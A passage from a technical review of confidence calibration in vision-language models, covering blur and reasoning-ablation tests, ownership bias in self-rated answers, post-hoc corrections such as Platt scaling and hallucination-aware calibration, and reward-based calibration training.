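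The models almost never refused to count things, even when counting was close to impossible. Across 208 attempts each, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini Pro Vision twice and Claude 3 Opus never. The models' 95% confidence intervals were far too narrow, as in Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's counting test. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained the true number, although Borszukovszki notes that a model's best guess was often reasonably close.

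### Blurring only what the question asks about

Damage to a whole photograph may leave the relevant detail readable. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, instead blurred only the part of the image that the question was about. One program found the object named in the question, and another traced its outline. If they couldn't find the object, Zhang blurred the whole image.

Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer with and without the blur. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

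$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the clear image and $q_i$ its probability with the blurred one. The result is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question when the result is below 0.05.

Across three benchmarks, six open models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, the share was only 6%, so the model was using the image in some way.

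Under this threshold, a question can count as insensitive even when the model's confidence changes noticeably. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% gives a divergence of just under 0.05. A stricter limit of 0.01 reduces Qwen3-VL-8B's share of insensitive questions from 41.5% to 24.5%. Insensitivity may also be reasonable in some cases, because a large dog is still recognizable after blurring.

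To test whether the blur reached the models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder, the part that converts the image into numbers for the language model. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur, the classifiers distinguished blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely first token changed on only 2% to 11% of those questions.

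Zhang concludes that the language model often fails to use information that the encoder provides. That is plausible, but the classifier only has to detect blur, so it doesn't show whether the encoder kept the detail needed for the answer.

Stated confidence had almost no relation to this sensitivity. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.05 across all six models. High stated confidence therefore does not indicate whether the answer depended on the relevant part of the image.

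Insensitivity is not a reliable sign of error either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

### Replacing parts of the written reasoning

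A model that reasons in writing before it states its confidence could use that text to judge its answer. Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether models do this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to state its confidence better. Both rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

The first test works as follows:

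1. The model answers a question. Its reply has a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer.
2. A different model writes five alternative versions of one part, such as the description.
3. The researchers put each version into the reply, keep the rest unchanged, and read off the probability the model gives to each confidence figure from 0 to 10.
4. They compare these probabilities for every pair of versions.

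The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which averages two KL divergences:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities with the two versions, and $M$ is their average. With logarithms to base 2, JSD is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no figure in common. Yang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. These are the shares of comparisons below that limit on four mathematics benchmarks:

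| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

JSD ignores how far apart the confidence figures are, which is a drawback here. Suppose a model states a confidence of 9 with 90% probability and 8 with 10% probability, and a new description changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. JSD is 0.09, and mean confidence falls only from 8.9 to 8.6. If the second figure were 0 instead of 8, JSD would still be 0.09, but mean confidence would fall from 8.1 to 5.4. A switch from always stating 9 to always stating 8 would give the maximum JSD of 1.

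The replacement descriptions are a bigger problem for the interpretation. The prompt for writing them specifies a different description that still fits the image and leads to the same answer. A good confidence figure should barely change when only the wording does, so the 40% is not evidence of a fault, and the other 60% are, if anything, harder to defend.

The answer replacements are more informative, because confidence in a right answer should differ from confidence in a wrong one. But some pairs may contain two wrong answers, which could properly receive the same low confidence.

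A second test avoids this problem by adding real errors. Yang and colleagues prepared over 18,000 sets of correct descriptions, reasoning and answers, then put one mistake in one part of each set, such as a wrong number in the description. Averaged over the three parts, confidence was only 5.9 points out of 100 higher for the correct version than for the flawed one in Qwen3-VL-4B, and 8.4 points higher in Qwen3-VL-8B. After calibration training, these differences fell to 5.3 and 6.5 points. The models' confidence changed least when the error was in the image description.

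Some of the errors were hard to notice. When the researchers showed pairs to another model, InternVL3.5-8B, it picked out the flawed version 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, a six-point difference is small for text that contradicts the image or contains an arithmetic mistake.

### Hiding the reasoning

Yang and colleagues also hid the reasoning from the model while it stated its confidence. Deleting the text would shift the position of everything after it, so they left the text in place and blocked the model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it generates a new one. The researchers switched it off for randomly selected reasoning tokens, hiding 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of them. The model could still see the image, the question and its answer.

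Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then increased again at 100%. Yang and colleagues had expected a steady decline, and concluded that the models don't meaningfully use their reasoning.

The rise may have another explanation. Hiding 75% of the tokens at random leaves disconnected fragments, which may look like poor reasoning, while hiding all of them leaves a question followed by an answer, which is a normal thing to rate. If so, the fall in confidence up to 75% would show that the text does have some influence.

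The two untrained models also didn't return to their original confidence. Across ten benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B was 4.3 points more confident with its full reasoning than with none, and Qwen3-VL-8B was 7.9 points more confident. The calibration-trained versions were about as confident with their reasoning as without it, with differences of −1.2 and −1.8 points.

Calibration training had nevertheless improved the 4-billion-parameter model's stated confidence, lowering its ECE on the same benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.116 and raising its AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764. Stated confidence can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones without relying on the written reasoning. The image, the question and the answer may be enough to judge how likely a mistake is.

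### Phrases that express doubt

Models often interrupt their reasoning with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". At least one such phrase appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's replies and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. Yang and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, and asked for the model's confidence at both points. The final answer was the same each time.

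Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of these comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B. Neither model became consistently less confident after expressing doubt. In one case, Qwen3-VL-4B interrupted itself six times, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

Confidence should not necessarily fall at these points, because "wait" often introduces a correction, and a model that has just fixed a mistake has reason to be more confident in its final answer. The test would have been more informative if the researchers had separated doubts that led to a correction from doubts that did not. It would also help to compare whole replies, to see whether those with many phrases like "wait" have wrong answers more often and lower stated confidence.

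Nearly all of these results come from mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers repeated the tests for sensitivity to errors and to hidden reasoning on InternVL3.5-8B and got similar results, but that model also contains a Qwen language model.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Stated confidence can change even when the question and answer stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using text-only questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They tested each of the four options by putting it into the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asking the model how likely it was to be correct. Because they tested every option, three quarters of the answers were wrong.

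All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase. For percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. Calibration was also worse for answers presented as the models' own.

The researchers call this an ownership bias. Their experiment had no neutral condition, such as an answer from an unnamed third person, so we can't tell whether the models rate their own answers too high, rate a user's answers too low, or both. Many of the "own" answers were also inserted by the researchers, and the model would never have chosen them. Nobody has yet shown the same effect with images, but every study of stated confidence that asks for an answer and a confidence figure in one reply has the model rate its own answer, which is the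 arrangement that produced the higher figures.

### How much of stated confidence is habit

Borszukovszki suggests that models learn to state high confidence because people prefer confident answers and training rewards what people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide some support by comparing six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The confidence percentages that the models stated were worse calibrated after this training in all six cases. This suggests that the later training worsens calibration, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding confident answers.

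The habit explanation fits Qwen2-VL-2B best, since it stated about 90% confidence for both a clear photograph and an almost black one. The explanation also fits Qwen3-VL-4B, whose AUROC of 0.537 is barely above chance.

However, a fixed habit doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3 Opus stated lower confidence as the image of the bridge became more blurred, and o3 stated much lower confidence than GPT-4.1 on hard questions. Even Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than chance in the strongest low light. The models probably start from a high default and adjust it too little, though some adjust it much more than others.

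VL-Calibration shows that a learned way of stating confidence can also be informative. Yang and colleagues suspect that calibration training teaches a model how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Their results on two broader benchmarks, MM-Vet and GQA, fit this suspicion, since training hardly changed AUROC on either and raised the smaller model's ECE on both. If they are right, a stated confidence of 70% describes how often the model is right on questions that look like this one. The user can't tell from it whether the model saw this image clearly or made a mistake in its reasoning about it.

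### What happens to repeated answers

The tests that alter or hide the reasoning do not measure sampled confidence, and neither do Ferdous or Borszukovszki and colleagues. Ferdous made the model choose the most likely token at every step, so repeated runs would have been identical.

Sampled confidence does fall, on average, when images are poor. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used open questions about photographs taken by blind people. It compared clear cases with cases where the photograph was poor, the question was vague, or the two didn't fit together. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent commercial model, semantic entropy was higher for the poor photograph in 81% of pairs of one poor and one clear case. The figure was 83% for vague questions and 75% for mismatches. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 85%, 89% and 80%.

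These percentages are AUROC values for telling difficult inputs from clear ones, whereas the earlier AUROC values were for telling right answers from wrong ones. To test errors separately, Wang and colleagues damaged clear images or questions and checked whether uncertainty rose more when the answer changed from right to wrong. They found only a weak link between increased uncertainty and these new errors. They also found that some methods may work partly because of answer length. For example, a poor photograph may lead to a longer answer, and repeated runs can differ more when answers are longer.

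Zhang's experiment allows a more direct prediction for yes/no questions. The first token usually decides the answer, so its probabilities determine how often "yes" and "no" appear in repeated runs. If blurring the relevant part of the image hardly changes those probabilities, it will hardly change sampled confidence either. Sampled confidence would then have the same weakness as stated confidence on many questions.

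Mistakes in reasoning may affect stated and sampled confidence differently. When a model reasons afresh before each of twenty sampled answers, an arithmetic slip in one run changes only that run's answer. When stated confidence comes from a single run, there are no other runs to offset the slip. But all twenty sampled runs start from the same image and may all misread it.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model calls a bag a "pouch" in every run. When the researchers altered the image slightly between runs, the answers split between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on a set of deliberately misleading images, where semantic entropy was low when the model's internal representation of the image was sharply defined and rose once they varied the image. The analysis covers only wrong answers,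 so by itself it doesn't show that varying the image separates them from right ones, whose entropy might also rise.

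## Correcting overconfident figures

The easiest way to correct a confidence figure is to change it after the model has answered, which is called post-hoc calibration. A developer collects answers that someone has marked right or wrong, checks how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right, and from then on shows users that percentage instead of 90%. Other corrections take more work because they gather more evidence about each answer or retrain the model.

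### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

In an invented example, a VLM answered 100 marked questions. It stated 86% confidence on average but got 44 right. The last two columns show the corrected figures from two common methods.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 35% | 28% |
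| 90% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 63% | 65% |

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the marked answers:

$$f(c) = \sigma(a\,c + d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, and the fitting procedure chooses $a$ and $d$ to make the observed right and wrong answers as probable as possible. In the example, $a$ is 5.64 and $d$ is −5.12. For a stated confidence of 90%, the sum inside the brackets is 5.64 × 0.9 − 5.12 = −0.04, which the curve converts to 49%.

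Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original figure never gets a lower corrected one, without assuming any particular curve. It starts from the observed share of right answers at each confidence level and merges neighboring levels that are in the wrong order. The model was right on 30% of its answers at 70% confidence but only 25% at 80%, so the method pools these 40 answers. Eleven of them are right, so both levels get a corrected figure of 27.5%.

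Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can work well with few marked answers, but it misses patterns that don't follow its curve. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but it may also fit chance variation when there are few answers at each confidence level.

### Results on the medical questions

Byun and colleagues applied both methods to the medical questions they had used to compare stated and sampled confidence. They fitted separate functions for closed and open questions and tested them on held-out questions. For the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. None of the prompts they tried reduced ECE nearly as much. The best one for open questions, which asks for three guesses, lowered it only to 0.356 for the same three models.

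The results are similar for all eight models. These are the mean ECEs:

| | Closed, sampled | Closed, stated | Open, sampled | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.179 | 0.209 | 0.312 | 0.422 |
| Platt scaling | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

After correction, most of the difference between open and closed questions disappears. Stated confidence is then slightly better calibrated than sampled confidence, but that doesn't make it more useful. Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence on closed questions shows the largest relative improvement, with ECE falling from 0.200 to 0.005. Its AUROC there is only 0.559, so the corrected figure probably stays close to the model's overall accuracy whatever the question.

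ACE falls much less than ECE. For the same three models, Platt scaling lowers the ACE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.109 on closed questions and from 0.418 to 0.100 on open ones. Most of the remaining error of about ten points is probably due to chance. If each test round uses a fifth of the 1,342 open questions and ACE sorts them into ten bins, each bin holds about 27 answers. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated at 50%, the share of right answers among 27 typically differs from 50% by about 8 points. ACE ignores whether the share is too high or too low, so these differences don't cancel out. Before correction, confidence is far too high in nearly every bin, so chance makes some errors bigger and others smaller, with little effect on the average.

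If this explanation is right, the remaining error should grow as the test sets shrink, and it does. The table gives the mean ACE of stated confidence on open questions after Platt scaling, next to the error that chance alone would produce with ten bins and an accuracy of 50%:

| Questions from | Open questions per test round | ACE after Platt scaling | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 268 | 0.104 | 0.08 |
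| SLAKE | 141 | 0.132 | 0.10 |
| VQA-Med-2019 | 87 | 0.160 | 0.14 |
| VQA-RAD | 40 | 0.222 | 0.19 |

The correction becomes unreliable with very little data. On the 64 yes/no questions from VQA-Med-2019, Platt scaling raised calibration error (ACE) in six of sixteen combinations of model and confidence measure. Byun and colleagues describe the reduction in calibration error as consistent, which is true of the pooled questions but not of this small set.

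### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Any strictly increasing function preserves that order, including ties, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. In the example with 100 answers, AUROC is 0.654 both before and after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression raises it slightly, to 0.658, because it merges two levels that were in the wrong order. In the pooled medical results, isotonic regression never changed AUROC by more than 0.017.

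A clinic that sends a radiologist the 10% of its scans with the lowest confidence would send the same scans after Platt scaling. The correction helps with rules that depend on the confidence value itself, such as accepting only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right.

Correcting the figures can change how answers rank by confidence in two cases. If a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as InternVL3-38B was on yes/no questions when asked for three guesses, the fitted curve slopes downwards and reverses the ranking. If a developer fits separate functions for open and closed questions, the ranking within each format stays the same, but the combined ranking can change. For example, an open answer at 95% may drop below a closed one at 90%, which is an improvement if the model is right less often on open questions.

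### When the images change

Post-hoc calibration assumes that new answers at a given confidence level will be correct as often as the marked answers at that level were. A different scanner, hospital or mix of questions can break this assumption.

The medical datasets show how large the problem could be. On SLAKE's open questions, Qwen3-VL-8B has a mean sampled confidence of 95.0% and an accuracy of 61.9%. On VQA-Med-2019's open questions, the figures are 89.9% and 41.3%. To work on VQA-Med-2019, a function fitted on SLAKE would have to turn a 5-point drop in confidence into a 21-point drop in accuracy, and nothing in the SLAKE data ensures that it will.

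Byun and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for a more complex correction, described below. They fitted it on one dataset, tested it on the other two, and found that the choice of dataset made relatively little difference. All three datasets contain radiology questions in English, so this is a mild test. It doesn't cover damaged images or another specialty such as dermatology.

Confidence is harder to correct on the food photographs in poor light. Qwen2-VL-2B stated almost the same confidence in all conditions, so no function of that figure alone could separate clear photographs from dark ones. A function fitted on the undamaged photographs, where the model was nearly always right, would raise its usual figure to about 99%. It would do the same on the darkest photographs, making the model's overconfidence there worse.

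A developer can refit the function on marked answers from the new images, but only after noticing the change. Alternatively, the developer can add a second measurement that does vary with the image.

### Adding a second signal

Byun and colleagues call their version of this idea hallucination-aware calibration (HAC). A hallucination, in this context, is an answer that doesn't come from the image, for example because the model relies on what is usually true. To detect hallucinations, they use VASE, a score that Liao and colleagues developed in 2025:

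1. The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered version that still shows the same medical content.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. For closed questions it matches "yes" and "no", and for open ones it uses a measure of text similarity.
3. It contrasts how the answers are distributed with each image and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution. A higher score indicates a more likely hallucination.

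The main version of HAC, HAC-Platt, adds this score to the Platt formula:

$$s(c, h) = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

Here $h$ is the VASE score, and $b$ should be negative, so that a likely hallucination lowers the corrected confidence. If $a$ is 3, $b$ is −1.5 and $d$ is −1.5, an answer with a stated confidence of 90% and a VASE score of 0.2 gets a corrected confidence of 71%. Another answer at 90% with a score of 1.5 gets 26%. An answer at 80% with a score of 0.2 gets 65%, so it ranks above the second answer at 90%, a change of order that Platt scaling alone could never produce.

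A second version, HAC-Gate, multiplies the original confidence by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the VASE score rises:

$$s(c, h) = c \cdot \sigma(-\alpha\,h + \beta)$$

This formula can only lower confidence, so it wouldn't help an underconfident model. Since all eight models are overconfident, the two versions perform about equally well.

These are the mean AUROCs for the eight models:

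| | Closed, sampled | Closed, stated | Open, sampled | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.612 | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.629 |
| HAC-Platt | 0.645 | 0.609 | 0.745 | 0.730 |

Byun and colleagues report an average gain of 7.3 points on open questions, and 10.1 points for stated confidence alone. Calibration error stays about the same as with ordinary Platt scaling. In all 160 fits, a higher original confidence never lowered the corrected confidence and a higher VASE score never raised it, so the VASE score works as intended.

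The 10-point gain for stated confidence is less impressive given the extra runs it requires. VASE already needs ten answers to the original question, and the agreement among them is itself a sampled confidence. It is therefore fairer to compare stated confidence with VASE, which has an AUROC of 0.730, to sampled confidence alone, which has 0.702. The difference is about 3 points.

How much the altered image adds also depends on the model. On open questions, the better of the two HAC-Platt results exceeds the best competing uncertainty score by 10.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 1.9 points for InternVL3-8B and 0.2 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely changes its answer between runs, so altering the image may add information that plain repetition doesn't.

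### A different signal for yes/no questions

VASE works less well on closed questions. Its correlation with correctness is −0.48 on open questions when the model's answer comes from sampling, but only −0.20 on closed ones. For sampled confidence on closed questions, AUROC rises by 7 to 9 points for the three Qwen3-VL models and by at most 1.4 points for the other five.

With only two possible answers, twenty runs often all agree, and the entropy then can't distinguish a fairly sure model from an extremely sure one. The logit margin can distinguish them after a single pass. It is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before it converts them to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 3 means a 95% probability of "yes", and a margin of 8 means 99.97%. Ten runs would all give "yes" about 61% of the time with the smaller margin and almost always with the larger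 one, so the two cases would often look identical from the sampled answers.

Byun and colleagues replaced VASE with this margin on closed questions, which raised AUROC by 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. When the original confidence is the model's stated figure, this method combines stated and token-based confidence and needs no repeated runs.

The margin has no obvious equivalent on open questions, where token probabilities are split between different wordings of the same answer. VASE compares groups of answers with the same meaning, so it suits open questions better. A product that handles both formats would therefore need both signals and a way to tell the formats apart.

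HAC gets most of its benefit from 10 to 25 marked answers, and the results change little beyond 100 to 200. The main burden is the extra computation for repeated runs. VASE adds about 48 generated tokens per closed question and 162 per open one, roughly two and four times as many as an answer with a stated confidence uses.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Post-hoc corrections don't change the figures the model itself states, but training can, so that the model states a better figure in a single reply. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each training question, a program scores them, and training makes replies with above-average scores more likely.

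The simplest useful reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for a reply depends on both:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

To see which figure pays best, suppose the model has a probability $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

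$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c$ equals $p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. At the best value of $c$, the average reward is $p^2$, so answering more questions correctly also raises the reward.

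The first $o$ in the reward closes a loophole. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With $o$ included, that answer earns 0, and a correct answer with 100% confidence earns 1.

The RLCR method trains text-only models with this reward, but the reward does not require a model to use the image or check its reasoning.

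### Separate figures for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* extends the same reward to images. The model first describes the image and states a visual confidence. It then writes its reasoning, states a reasoning confidence and gives the answer. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two figures:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. If the model's confidence is 90% for its description and 30% for its reasoning, the overall confidence is 45%, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%.

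The Brier reward trains the overall figure, since a program can check the answer. The training data has no labels for whether a description is right, so the method estimates a target from two measurements:

- **Dependence on the image.** The program hides 80% of the image and measures how much the model's token probabilities for its description change, using the KL divergence. A large change suggests that the description depended on the image.
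- **Certainty about the wording.** The program computes the average entropy of the tokens in the description. A low entropy means that the model strongly preferred the words it chose.

The target is high when the first value is high and the second is low. The program scales the target relative to the other replies in the same training batch, and the reward penalizes the squared difference between the stated visual confidence and the scaled target. Because of this scaling, a typical description gets a target near 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are correct, so we shouldn't read the visual confidence as the probability that the model has seen the image correctly.

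The target is also only a rough guide to accuracy. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 image descriptions, the underlying score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

Finally, when a reply scores below average, the method raises the penalty by up to 10% for description tokens with low visual certainty and lowers it by up to 10% for those with high certainty.

The training used 12,000 visual reasoning problems. These are the averages over thirteen benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B, with the parts of the method added one at a time:

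| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence figure | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two figures, same reward | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| With the visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| With changed penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two confidence figures makes almost no difference on its own. The improvement over RLCR comes from giving the visual figure its own target.

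Much of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. Before training, accuracy plus ECE is 94%, which suggests that the model's average stated confidence was about 94%. If the model had kept stating that confidence after its accuracy rose to 72.7%, its ECE would have been about 0.21. By this estimate, higher accuracy accounts for roughly two thirds of the reduction and lower confidence for the rest. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence figures themselves improved.

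Some of the figures from before training look wrong. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the 4B model has an accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.773, but at that accuracy overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.486. For the 8B model, *VL-Calibration* gives the average ECE before training as 0.401 in its results table and 0.204 in the text. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but Yang and colleagues found a similar drop in ECE when they evaluated the 4B model separately.

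### Images that are missing or unfamiliar

In a further test, the 4B model answered DynaMath questions with and without their images. Without the image, the questions are unanswerable, so confidence should drop sharply:

| Version | Confidence with image | Confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93% | 70% |
| RLCR | 94% | 53% |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

This result is the clearest evidence that calibration training can make stated confidence respond to the image. It also qualifies the finding that the trained model's confidence barely depended on its written reasoning, because the tests behind that finding left the image in place. But a missing image is an extreme case and resembles the heavily masked images used in training, so the result doesn't show whether confidence would fall if a single detail were blurred.

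The method also works less well on some unfamiliar material. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE fell only from 0.474 to 0.335. On the everyday photographs of A-OKVQA, the untrained 4B model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.022. VL-Calibration lowered this slightly to 0.017, but the strongest competing method raised it to 0.112, so training that helps on mathematics can worsen calibration elsewhere.

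The method also improved two other models. It reached an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.767 with Qwen3-VL-30B, and an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.701 with InternVL3.5-4B. Nobody has tested it on models above 30 billion parameters.

The main results don't include post-hoc calibration, which makes the practical value of the training harder to judge. Platt scaling would probably bring RLCR's ECE of 0.167 close to the full method's 0.098 with little computation, so a lower ECE alone is a weak reason to retrain a model. A higher AUROC is a better reason, because Platt scaling can't raise it. Byun and colleagues make a related criticism of recent medical research, which has tried reinforcement learning and debates between several models but often neglected simple post-hoc methods.

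### Training token-based confidence

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), Du, Wang and colleagues trained a model's token-based confidence rather than its stated confidence. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,936 questions, and added noise to the important parts of each image. Several of them had also worked on the interrogation method for medical questions.

The score is the negative mean of the $k$ highest log-probabilities at each token, averaged over the reply. If one candidate token dominates, the others have very low probabilities, so the score is high. The score is not a probability, and in the paper's worked examples it lies between about 15 and 17.

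The confidence part of the reward has two terms:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha \tanh(\beta\,\Delta C) + (2o - 1)\,C$$

$\Delta C$ is the confidence with the clear image minus the confidence with the noisy one, so the first term rewards a model whose confidence drops when the image gets worse. In the second term, the model gains $C$, its normalized confidence on the clear image, when it is right and loses $C$ when it is wrong.

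The training made confidence more sensitive to the image. With noisy images, confidence fell by an average of 1.39 points on the score's own scale after training, compared with 0.32 before. With mosaic effects, the untrained model's confidence rose by 0.11, while the trained model's fell by 0.86.

Calibration hardly improved. On the clear images of MathVision, ECE fell from 0.646 to 0.622 and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594. According to a separate table, the training also raised accuracy on that benchmark from 23.0% to 26.4%. This gain of 3.4 points is larger than the 2.4-point fall in ECE, so the model may not have become any less confident.

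The second term of the reward may explain the poor result. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average value of this term is $(2p-1)\,C$, which is maximized by the highest possible $C$ when $p$ is above 0.5 and the lowest when $p$ is below 0.5. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the term therefore favors the highest possible confidence, whereas the Brier reward would favor 60%. The term teaches a model to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but not to match its confidence to its accuracy.

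Du and colleagues also report an average accuracy gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, but for a larger system that samples several answers, weights each vote by confidence, and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to provide criticism and additional votes. On MathVision, this system raised accuracy from 23.0% to 38.0% without the confidence training and to 42.4% with it, so most of the improvement came from the extra runs and the stronger model.

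### Teaching a model its own sampled confidence

Training can also aim to make a single reply provide an estimate of the sampled confidence, so that repeated runs aren't needed afterward. For each training question, the developer runs the model many times, computes how often it gives its most common answer, and trains it to state that share. This approach, often called distillation, doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

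SaySelf, a method for text-only models, first trains on labels based on the consistency of repeated answers and on explanations from GPT-4, then applies reinforcement learning. *VL-Calibration* adapted SaySelf to images as one of its baselines and reports better average results than the strongest baseline.

Distillation can't remove errors in the sampled confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the training teaches it to state 100% confidence in that answer. In the medical results, the benefit depends on the model. If the training left the answers unchanged, perfect imitation of sampled confidence would roughly halve LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ACE on open questions but would make both ACE and AUROC worse for Qwen3-VL-8B.

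Another option is to run the model several times, ask for a stated confidence each time, and combine the figures, as SteerConf does. Byun and colleagues suggest this kind of hybrid for users with enough computing capacity but didn't test it.

### What each correction requires

| Correction | Marked answers | Token probabilities | Model runs per question | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | Probably 100–200 | No | 1 for stated, 10–20 for sampled | No |
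| Platt scaling with VASE | 100–200 | No | 20, plus those for the original confidence | No |
| Platt scaling with the yes/no margin | Probably 100–200 | Yes | No extra runs | No |
| VL-Calibration | 12,000 | In training only | 1 | Yes |
| Training of token-based confidence | 1,936 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Distilled sampled confidence | None | No | 1, after many in training | Yes |

Users of a commercial model that returns only text can apply Platt scaling to its stated confidence. They can also use VASE, which works with the text of the answers, but they have to pay for twenty more runs. The yes/no margin requires access to token probabilities, and the training methods require access to the model's weights.

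A developer can combine these corrections, for example by training a model to rank its answers better and then fitting Platt scaling to the new confidence scores. The scaling must come after the training, because a function fitted earlier would no longer match the model's confidence. The same applies when a provider updates a commercial model, so users need to keep a set of marked questions and refit the function after every update.
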